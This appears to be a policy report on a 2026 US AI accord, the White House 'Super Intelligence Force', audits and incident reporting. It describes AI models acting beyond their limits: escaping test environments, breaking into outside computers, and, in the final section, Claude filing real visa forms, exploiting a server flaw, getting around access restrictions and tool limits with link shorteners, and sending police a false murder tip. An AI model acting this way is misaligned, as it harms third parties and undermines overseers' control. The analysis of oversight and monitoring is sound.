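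In the clause about hacking, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to prevent behavior that all three had disclosed in their own models over the summer. The White House's 2025 Action Plan had treated control of models mainly as a research problem. The accord, which Trump signed, treats a model acting outside its instructions as a danger that companies must manage.

The third layer also addresses the right problem. In 2023 seven companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, partly through independent experts, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Such tests can show that a model gives dangerous answers about viruses, while an auditor of controls checks whether the company would notice if a model misbehaved and what it would do next. Several of the summer's failures were failures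 of control, such as OpenAI's failure to monitor its models as they tried to escape.

However, the commitments are vague where they would constrain a company most. The controls must be "robust", but the signers set no measure of robustness. They promised to fix problems, but not to pause training or delay a model's release until the problems were fixed. The Accord is therefore far from the slowdown that Amodei had asked for. Under the Accord, reports go to the board, but not to the government or the public. By contrast, the companies that signed Biden's commitments promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations.

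The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signers also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start, but David Sacks, Trump's adviser, seems to disagree with them about how much more should follow. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

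### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", meaning that the signers ought to keep their word but no court will make them. He also called it "almost like a constitution", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The comparison is poor because the Accord, unlike a constitution, sets up no offices with powers. It has no penalties and had no timeline when Trump signed it.

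A company that does nothing to meet its commitments pays no fine and can keep selling its models, though it might face bad publicity and an angry social media post from the president. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that told customers about an audit that never took place, but it would have little basis for a case against one that said nothing.

Companies that signed the Accord still have some reason to keep their commitments. Trump said that about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and the Force now has a working group on the Accord. After the June export controls, few companies will want to ignore the president's agreement.

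But that pressure has little to do with the Accord's terms. The administration might say nothing if a company it favors skips its audit, and the commerce secretary might still send a letter to an out-of-favor company that has done everything it promised.

### The case for working with companies

On the day of the signing, Robles reported that Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Vance had taken roughly the same position in Paris in February 2025, and the summer's break-ins had not changed his view of how to respond.

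The voluntary approach has considerable advantages. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has failed for most of the year to agree on a single AI law. The companies understand their own systems better than any official does, and the best controls may change every few months. Engineers who have just found an embarrassing fault may also discuss it more freely with a government that is working with them than with one that could prosecute them.

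OpenAI gave Trump a useful example of voluntary restraint on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without being ordered to by a regulator. Altman said on television the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant "not training a model".

But that same day the New York Times published its report on the internal warnings that OpenAI's managers had brushed aside. Together, the two stories about the company show fairly well that self-regulation depends on managers choosing to make it work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" because the consequences of such incidents will grow as the models improve.

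A joint agreement eases some of the competitive pressure on managers because six companies commit to the same steps at once. Audits are cheap for companies of this size, but none of them promised the more expensive step of holding back a finished model while a competitor sells its own. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

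### The deadlines of 3 December

For its first two months, the Accord had no deadlines. The White House published them after members of the Force met the signers on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadlines do not apply to Microsoft and Amazon because they never signed.

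By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

This is a real improvement on the September text. An outsider can now ask on New Year's Day whether Meta has an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. Missing a published date also embarrasses a company and the White House more than having no dates to meet.

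A company can meet the December deadline for auditors just by signing a contract with one. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to examine the controls of a very complicated business before the board committee meets, and the minimum standards could take effect on the day of that meeting. Directors may therefore learn from the first review that the company has a team, an auditor and a document, but learn very little about whether the controls work.

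The standards are also "internal", so each company can write its own. One might require an alarm whenever a test model reaches the internet, while another might only check its logs monthly, and both would have met the deadline. The White House said the controls are meant, among other things, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but it did not say how often a company may fail at this and still comply.

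### An auditor finds a failure

Suppose a company called Marlow has signed the Accord and met every deadline. In March 2027 its outside auditor discovers that the alarm meant to go off when a test model reaches the internet has been broken for six weeks. The logs for those weeks are incomplete, so nobody can rule out that a model broke into another company's computers.

The auditor tells Marlow's internal safety team, which repairs the alarm within a day. The auditor also reports to the board committee. The directors ask for a full search of the records and want to postpone the next model until it is finished. Marlow's chief executive disagrees because the alarm works again, a rival launched a new model last week, and the search could take two months.

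The committee can take the matter to the full board, which can overrule the chief executive or fire him. The strength of this check depends on who controls the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who defied him could lose their seats at the next board election, which limits the committee's independence there.

If the board sides with the chief executive, the auditor can do little more than write a more critical report or resign. The Accord doesn't require it to tell the government, and its contract probably requires it to keep Marlow's secrets. It may also be reluctant to press the issue if it wants Marlow's business next year.

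The government would learn of the failure only if Marlow reported it voluntarily or an employee leaked it. California requires the largest frontier developers to report serious incidents, but a broken alarm with no known victim might not count as one. The Commerce Department could threaten export controls, and the Force could ask Marlow for an explanation, but only if they learned of the failure. Neither Marlow's customers nor the company whose computers the model may have entered would know about it.

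Under federal law, if the auditor of a public company's accounts finds what looks like a serious illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the auditor must report formally to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so itself. The Accord has no equivalent of this last step, which stops a board from keeping the problem from the regulator.

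### Wheeler's objection

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Barack Obama and now writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The December deadlines came two months after his article and mostly support his view. Each company picks its auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and writes the standards for the audit. In the example, Marlow could have hired the auditor to examine only its commercial products. The auditor would then never have looked at the test machines and could honestly have issued a clean report.

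This matters more for AI than for bookkeeping. After about a century of argument, accountants have detailed rules for valuing a warehouse full of goods, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a company monitors its models well enough. Until such rules exist, the public can learn little from the word "independent" except who employs the auditor.

### Kupor's reply, and whether it holds

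Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who heads the federal government's personnel office and is a vice chair of the Force, disputes the charge that the Accord is toothless. He argues that audits and reports to the board carry consequences under securities law.

This reasoning is plausible because federal law forbids companies that sell shares, whether public or private, to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Once an auditor has put a serious failure in writing and the board has read it, the company can hardly claim later that it didn't know. If it keeps telling investors that its controls are sound, it risks lawsuits from shareholders and a case from the Securities and Exchange Commission. A voluntary audit would therefore create a legal risk that the company did not have before.

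A written internal warning was an important part of a shareholder lawsuit against Google, one of the signers. In 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed the private data of users of Google+, its social network. An internal memo warned managers that disclosure would bring trouble, and the company kept quiet. Its parent, Alphabet, meanwhile told investors that the risks to its business had not changed materially. A federal appeals court let the lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

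The argument has limits, however, and they are fairly serious.

Companies can often withhold information legally. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that an omission violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes one of the company's other statements misleading. Marlow could keep the auditor's report to itself and avoid specific claims about its alarms. Vague assurances, such as "we take safety seriously", seldom lead to liability because courts assume that investors do not rely on them.

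General warnings also offer some protection. In the leaked prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a warning makes it hard for investors to complain later that they weren't told of the danger. The Google case suggests that this protection fails if a company describes something as a possibility when it has already happened.

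A deeper problem is that securities law protects investors. A broken alarm matters under that law if a reasonable investor would care about it, and investors care about the share price. A hospital whose computers a model breaks into is not an investor, and its loss might be terrible for the hospital but trivial for a trillion-dollar company. Lawsuits also tend to come after the harm, often years later, so they can deter carelessness but cannot stop a particular release.

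Kupor might do better to rely on corporate law, which governs directors' duties to their company. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, a Delaware judge ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its planes. The board had no committee responsible for safety. Directors who set up such a committee under the Accord, receive a report of a broken alarm and ignore it would have trouble defending themselves in court. But the Boeing directors' insurers paid the settlement, and the case began only after the crashes.

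Audits themselves have a less encouraging record in banking. Three large American banks failed in early 2023, and the accounting firm KPMG had audited all of them. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that KPMG had known for years about problems that led to the failures. KPMG completed its audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed, and it never told First Republic's board of its doubts about whether that bank could survive. The staff, who were arguing for tougher regulation, concluded that KPMG had so far faced "no meaningful consequences". KPMG has stood by its audits. These audits were backed by settled standards, a federal regulator and securities law, whereas an AI auditor's work is backed only by securities law, and only in part.

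Wheeler's objection still holds after Kupor's reply. The legal risk Kupor describes depends on what the auditor writes down, and the company decides what the auditor examines. The risk may even make audits less thorough, because a cautious lawyer who knows that a frank report could become evidence will advise the company to order a narrow one.

### An agency or a standards body

One remedy would be a federal AI agency with the power to set standards, demand records and punish companies that fall short. Trump objects to creating one. On the morning of the signing, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said the government would not support calls for guardrails.

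Other objections to a new agency are stronger. Only Congress could give it such powers, and it would have to hire experts whom the companies pay far more than the government can. The testing center's trouble keeping a director suggests this would be hard. The agency might also still be enforcing rules in 2030 that it wrote for the models of 2026. On the other hand, an agency could have read the auditor's report on Marlow without Marlow's permission, a power that a voluntary agreement cannot provide.

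In September 2026, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a middle option in which an independent body would set standards for AI safety. This would address Wheeler's complaint. If an outside body decided what an auditor must examine and how long an alarm may be broken before the failure counts as serious, Marlow could not limit the audit to its commercial products. Investors and customers could also compare companies' results.

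Accounting again offers a model. Experts at a private organization, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, write the rules for American companies' accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to follow them. Without government enforcement, a standards body for AI could only publish advice. The administration could provide some enforcement without a new law, for example by buying models only from companies that pass an audit to the body's standards. The Pentagon's contracts alone would give companies a strong reason to comply.

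Such a body would be hard to keep independent. The signers of the Accord have agreed to meet and develop standards themselves, and three of them were already discussing a standards body of their own. Any standards body would need their knowledge and help. But if they also choose its members and fund it, they would again be defining their own oversight, this time through another organization. The Senate staff who investigated KPMG made this complaint about accounting, which already has a regulator created by Congress. They found that the industry had undermined the regulator from the beginning, and that auditors in practice "create their own standards and follow their own rules".

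## The Super Intelligence Force: members, charter and first meeting

The Accord put no official in charge of checking that the companies kept their promises. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, and one of its working groups now follows up on the Accord. In the same announcement, he filled a job that had been empty since the spring.

### Six months without an AI czar

"AI czar" is an informal title for the White House official who coordinates AI policy across the agencies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held the role from the start of Trump's second term until March 2026, and Trump did not replace him for about six months. During those six months, the administration ordered its voluntary testing framework and took two Anthropic models off the market, and several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models.

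Other officials took over parts of the work, most visibly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. Those warnings help explain why Trump put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse for software flaws, and why White House officials sent Amazon's chief executive to Bessent in June.

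Sacks kept much of his influence after leaving the czar's job. He still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers with Michael Kratsios, and he has defended the administration's position several times, including on the export controls on Anthropic.

At the start of October Trump said he would name a new czar within three or four days, and he chose Jay Clayton. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, became director of national intelligence only in the summer of 2026. That job is good preparation in one respect, because he has to coordinate 18 intelligence agencies, most of them in departments he does not run. Curi reported that people expect him to bring the same cohesion to AI policy.

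Clayton will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is unusual work for an intelligence director, whose office mostly studies foreign threats. He can see what the spy agencies know about Chinese models, and he already works with the National Security Agency, which runs the classified hacking benchmark. The drawback is that intelligence agencies keep secrets by habit, and the White House had already refused to publish its testing framework.

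### Who sits on the Force

Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The division of work in the table comes from *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026).

| Person | Main job | Part in the Force |
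|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair; co-leads the working group on the Accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; leads the committee on reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair; leads the committee on critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair; leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility |
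| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Co-leads the working group on the Accord |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science advisers | Leads the risk study |

Some of these assignments are a little surprising. Kupor runs the government's personnel office, but his committee covers power grids and banks, which other agencies normally help protect. His first task was to ask the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, so his role may be closer to consulting industry than protecting it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is not one of the four leaders, although his department tests frontier models and used its export powers in June.

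The Force has no statutory authority, no budget and no fixed place in the government, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders all have other full-time jobs. Without a budget, they presumably have to borrow staff from their own agencies, and agency heads may not want to lend any when they are busy.

Ferguson has the most immediate legal power over the companies. Before Trump announced the Force, Ferguson had opened a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. Stan wrote on 4 October that formal demands for information were likely within weeks. These demands are similar to subpoenas, and courts can enforce them. Ten months earlier, Ferguson's commission had dropped an AI case from the Biden years.

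The investigation also complicates the open dialogue that Clayton wants the Force to have with frontier developers. If Anthropic's engineers tell the Force frankly what went wrong in a test, they are also telling Ferguson, who is investigating their company. Anthropic's lawyers will want to read that account first, and they may take out the most useful parts. A rule barring Ferguson's investigators from using what companies tell the Force would reduce the problem, but it would also let a careless company shield damaging facts by volunteering them.

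### The factions

Curi describes competing camps in the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worry that new regulation, or a slowdown in developing models, would reduce competition among frontier companies.

Calling the camps "factions" overstates their differences. The reviews that Bessent and Wiles support are voluntary, and Sacks defended the mandatory export controls in June. Michael dislikes regulation but has not been lenient toward AI companies. He was the Pentagon's main voice in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Kupor told Axios that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win. They may share that aim, but they disagree about how much checking the country can do and still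 win.

Sacks leads the study of AI's risks, and Michael is designing the system through which companies report problems. Two of the officials most wary of new rules will therefore gather much of the evidence on whether the country needs them. The Force reports to Wiles and Trump.

This arrangement could weaken the Force's findings. In September Sacks said that the companies' warnings were not purely altruistic, so he may ask for more proof than anyone can yet provide. But the arrangement could also make an alarming finding more persuasive to Trump. He could easily dismiss a safety campaigner's warning as part of the "hoax", but would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from Sacks.

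### Leadership, risk and overregulation

Trump and Clayton described the Force's purpose differently. Trump wrote that it would keep America in the lead, and would "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". That could include protection from dangerous AI, but he named no danger when he stated the purpose. According to Fortune, he listed consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies as people the Force would talk to. Religious organizations are an unusual choice for a group about technology and security. Trump may have been thinking of his own voters, many of whom want AI regulated.

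In his Wall Street Journal interview, which Deccan Chronicle summarized, Clayton gave the Force two tasks, assessing risk and preventing overregulation. Assessing risk means producing a report, and an honest one could reach any conclusion, including that the companies need strict rules. Preventing overregulation assumes from the start that rules should be limited. It is also much easier, because the Force could do it by recommending no rules at all. But objecting to overregulation implies that some regulation is right, so if the Force recommended a narrow duty for five or six companies, Clayton could defend it as consistent with what he told the Journal.

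Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official, explained the reasoning behind the Force on 7 October in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. In his account, the United States should lead in identifying new threats, especially from adversaries, and resist both overregulation and regulatory capture.

Overregulation and capture call for opposite precautions. The usual way to avoid overregulation is to let companies manage their own risks, since they know their systems and don't want to restrict their own products unnecessarily. But the largest companies may write rules to suit themselves, so capture is usually avoided by keeping them out of the rule-writing. A small developer that did not attend the White House lunch has more reason to fear capture, since the government could later require the audits that six large companies had designed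 for themselves.

So far the administration has worried more about overregulation. Around 21 September, Trump said the government would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice. A week later he signed an Accord that encourages the companies to meet and set their own standards. Nguyen calls this an overlooked concession and a change of tone. It was a move toward self-regulation, just as Trump began to take the industry's warnings more seriously in public.

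### Clayton on being first

Clayton himself thinks that not being first in AI increases the risk, much as the White House argued in the 2025 Action Plan.

He is right about at least one kind of risk. If China's intelligence services had a model that could break into American power companies, and American defenders had only a weaker one, those companies would be in danger however well the American model had been tested.

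The argument for being first is weaker for accidents. The summer's break-ins came from American companies' models, partly because those companies were building the most capable ones. Whoever is first runs into new failures before anyone has learned how to prevent them. The size of the lead also matters. A developer with a six-month lead could use two months for testing and still be first, but one with a two-week lead could not. The case for being first is therefore also a case for measuring the lead and deciding how much of it to use for safety. Kupor described Trump's orders to the group in roughly these terms, without the figures: nothing may create a bottleneck for innovation, and America must stay ahead while finding a safe path.

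### The meeting of 15 October

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter, which established it for 120 days. It divided its work among the three committees and the working group on the Accord. Clayton said the next day that the members had also agreed on a procedure for ensuring that the companies carry out the Accord. Michael's committee will work out how companies should warn the government of breaches and other problems.

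The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited and Stan reported. A first meeting is mostly about organization, so this is weak evidence about what the Force will recommend in February, though it fits with Clayton's other remarks about working within existing law.

The meeting's main product was a commission for a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold lists its three areas:

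- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning ones that serve both peaceful and harmful purposes;
- model control and accountability.

Biden's order and Trump's Action Plan covered the first two areas, though the second area goes beyond the hacking benchmark that Trump ordered in June.

The word "accountability" in the third area raises the question of who should be responsible for the damage when a model does something its developer did not intend, which technical research cannot settle. The advisers could interpret the word narrowly, to mean keeping good logs, or broadly, to include deciding who pays the victim.

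The study does not cover AI's effects on jobs. Clayton said reports on the workforce and the economy would go to the Department of Labor. Child safety and privacy are also outside the study's three areas, although the consumer and religious groups on Trump's list are likely to raise them.

The council is an awkward choice for judging the AI industry. Most of its first 13 members, whom Trump appointed in March 2026, were technology executives and investors. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both later signed the Accord, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. They understand the technology, and Zuckerberg and Huang know what their engineers worry about. But a finding that frontier models need outside control would affect their companies, so the clause against regulatory capture ought to apply here if it applies at all.

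One safeguard is a 1972 statute that requires federal advisory committees, including the council, to hold most of their meetings in public and make their papers available, with exceptions for classified material. If the advisers' report follows the usual practice, outside scientists will be able to read it and point out errors, which they cannot do with the testing framework.

### Using the laws that exist

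Four days after the meeting, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the Force as focusing on current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

Clayton took a similar approach at the SEC. When companies began raising money by selling new cryptocurrencies, the agency applied securities law from the 1930s instead of writing special rules. In 2018 he told senators that every such offering he had seen was a security. This approach was quick, needed no action from Congress, and stopped some frauds. But honest companies had to learn the rules from lawsuits against other companies, and the argument over which cryptocurrencies were securities lasted for years.

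AI developers may find existing law even less clear. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, so carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction. If a model breaks into a hospital's network while its developer's engineers believe it is offline, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

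The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent, and it has treated careless data security as unfair in many cases. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that lets its models escape from tests. However, the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offense under this general ban. It must first obtain an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. The ban on unfair practices also mainly protects consumers, while most victims of the summer's break-ins were organizations.

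Both agencies normally act after something has gone wrong. Neither can require a company to test a model or to wait for the results. Kupor said that the Force might propose dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, though he thought it too early to know. Under such a plan, the banking regulators would oversee AI in banks and the Food and Drug Administration would oversee it in medicine. These agencies know their industries well, but the plan would not settle who oversees a model that is still in its developer's laboratory, where the summer's failures began.

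### Five proposals for the Force

Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations is the fullest outside advice on how the Force could use its 120 days. He expects Clayton to give the six signers implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory organization for AI. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, also says Clayton may permit this.

Clayton knows this kind of organization well from his time at the SEC, where he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. This gives it more power than a body that only writes standards.

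FINRA's strength comes from a statute, though. A firm that wants to sell shares to the public generally has to be a member, and the SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules. Without a similar law, a company that belonged to an AI version could respond to a fine by leaving. Nguyen expects the Force to consider whether the government needs new powers over such a body, from the president or from Congress. Even without new powers, the Force's approval would have some value, because competitors who agree on conditions for releasing their products risk an antitrust case from Ferguson's commission or the Justice Department.

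The first of Nguyen's five proposals is about who decides what "safe" means. He expects companies left to themselves to measure whether AI can develop itself, how good it is at hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. National security officials might also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups might want to know whether it leaks personal data. He suggests that a body with experience of testing AI, such as Sandia National Laboratories, should represent the security agencies, and that civil society groups should nominate an organization to represent them. The science advisers' three areas are fairly close to the list Nguyen expects from the companies, so his warning seems to apply to the Force's study too.

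His second proposal is meant to give the Force more legitimacy. FINRA has thousands of members and a board that includes directors from outside the industry, whereas six companies would be judging themselves. Nguyen would add a second class of members, including hospitals and banks that use frontier models, government laboratories and public interest groups. They could advise on standards and, if the companies ignored them, complain publicly or appeal to an official the Force had chosen. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would also have a forum.

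A broader membership would slow decisions. Six companies agreed on the Accord in about a week, but a body that included banks, campaigners and foreign governments might need a year to agree on the definition of an incident. Nguyen's design partly addresses this by letting the new members join discussions but not veto decisions. That also limits what they can do if all six companies want a weak standard.

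He also wants the Force and the new body to agree on how companies notify the government of serious incidents, a task close to the one Michael's committee received a week later. His other two subjects are the safety of open-weight models, which the June framework leaves out, and competition with China, where he favors dialogue between the two governments. Talks with China would be harder for this Force because its members often describe AI as a race America has to win, but each government has reason to want a warning if the other loses control of a model.

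### The work since, and the end of the 120 days

The Force's most visible work since October has been with the companies. On 3 December, Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios met representatives of the six signers and agreed on the deadlines for the Accord. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the Force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, instead of separately. This should simplify communication. It is also a step toward the self-regulatory body that Nguyen predicted, but without the outside members he recommended.

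After the meeting, the White House and the companies also said that recent advances in AI pose no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography, the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. Faisal notes that the statement followed days of speculation about a breakthrough. A group that can answer such rumors quickly is useful. But the companies have a commercial interest in reassuring people, so the statement would be more convincing if it came from the testing center and included the analysis.

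The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if they began with the meeting of 15 October, or on 1 February if they began with Trump's announcement. Kupor has said the aim is not to write a "Ph.D. dissertation", and the schedule leaves little time for a long report. The science advisers have to finish early enough for the Force to read their report, debate it and turn it into recommendations, and the holidays fall within the 120 days.

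The limit seems to apply to the Force itself as well as to its report, since the White House said that the charter established the group for 120 days. Trump could extend that term with a signature. If he does not, the Force will close 12 days after the last of the Accord's deadlines, when the companies' auditors may have barely started work. The members would then have to find an agency within the 120 days to take over Michael's reporting system and the working group on the Accord.

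## Reporting AI incidents to the government: the visa application case

The Force got its first case on 9 October 2026, five days after Trump announced its creation and six days before its first official meeting. Anthropic told the Force's leaders that a model had been misusing government websites during tests, including by applying for American visas.

### What the models did

The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website, all for non-immigrant visas, which tourists and temporary workers need. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote a department official as saying that the government had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked any of its systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that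 the applications were incomplete and that the model filed them after practice environments had failed to load. If that is right, the model was probably supposed to fill in a copy of the form and used the real one instead.

Anthropic published its own account the same day but did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four kinds. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, which presumably includes the visa applications. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

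More details are public about a false murder tip. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. In it, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the site gave no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

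Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. That seems fair for the visa forms and the tip, but Anthropic can take little credit for the outcome in Philadelphia. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Without the spam label, detectives might have searched for a witness who did not exist.

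Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This would explain the visa forms if the practice pages had failed to load. It explains the tip poorly, because the model was doing roughly what its instructions allowed. Better training might help with the first problem, but the second needed more careful instructions.

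### When Anthropic knew

- **May:** The model submits the first visa application.
- **18 July:** Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip.
- **August:** The model submits 19 more visa applications.
- **Late September:** Anthropic discovers the incidents.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police.
- **8 October:** Anthropic tells the State Department.
- **9 October:** Anthropic tells the Force and publishes its report.

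The authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was 81 days, which the police called "unacceptable". But Anthropic did not discover the tip until more than two months after it was sent, and then took perhaps one to two weeks to tell anyone outside the company.

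So the larger failure was in monitoring, and a rule requiring prompt reporting would not have fixed it. The deadline under such rules usually runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records carefully has more to report, and more embarrassment to face, than one that seldom looks.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Turning off the internet is the more dependable measure, but it is temporary and makes it harder to test models that will work on the live web. It does not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where unintended actions may also occur.

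### The warning of 9 October

Clayton, Ferguson, Kupor and Michael responded within hours in a statement to Axios, describing the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone it had harmed. They also told every company in the industry to disclose incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

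They wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional". Curi and colleagues called this a mandate and a break with an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name".

The mandate's legal basis is unclear. The four leaders called it a "critical national security obligation" and mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, presumably the Accord. But the Accord does not mention reporting incidents to the government, and only six of the companies covered by the warning signed it. The leaders named no penalty, and another part of the government would have to impose one.

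A prosecution over the visa forms themselves looks unlikely. Making a false statement on a visa application is a federal crime only if the person does so knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the applications at the time. The word "fraudulent" in the statement therefore goes beyond what the public evidence supports.

When a company is already under investigation, hiding an incident is more dangerous for it than the incident itself. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged a $100,000 payment to the hackers and hid the theft from the commission. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and he received probation. Ferguson's commission is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI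 over escaped agents, so an executive at either company who hid a similar incident from it could face the same charges. The precedent would not apply to a company that is merely slow to report an incident, or to one the commission is not investigating.

The administration has other options that do not require proving a crime. The commerce secretary could send another export letter like the one in June, though he would have to connect a late report to a danger abroad. Agencies could also stop buying from the company. That threat may be enough for a developer with Pentagon contracts, especially because one of the four people who signed the warning is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

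The warning may discourage the reports it calls for. Anthropic came forward voluntarily, and the Force's leaders publicly accused it of fraudulent use of government systems. They also threatened companies that report late, without promising any benefit for reporting early. In American aviation, by contrast, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. This encourages pilots to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. AI companies, too, are often the only ones who can see what their models did.

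### Emil Michael's reporting system

At its first meeting, the Force assigned Michael's committee to turn the demand into a working system. Stan reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues".

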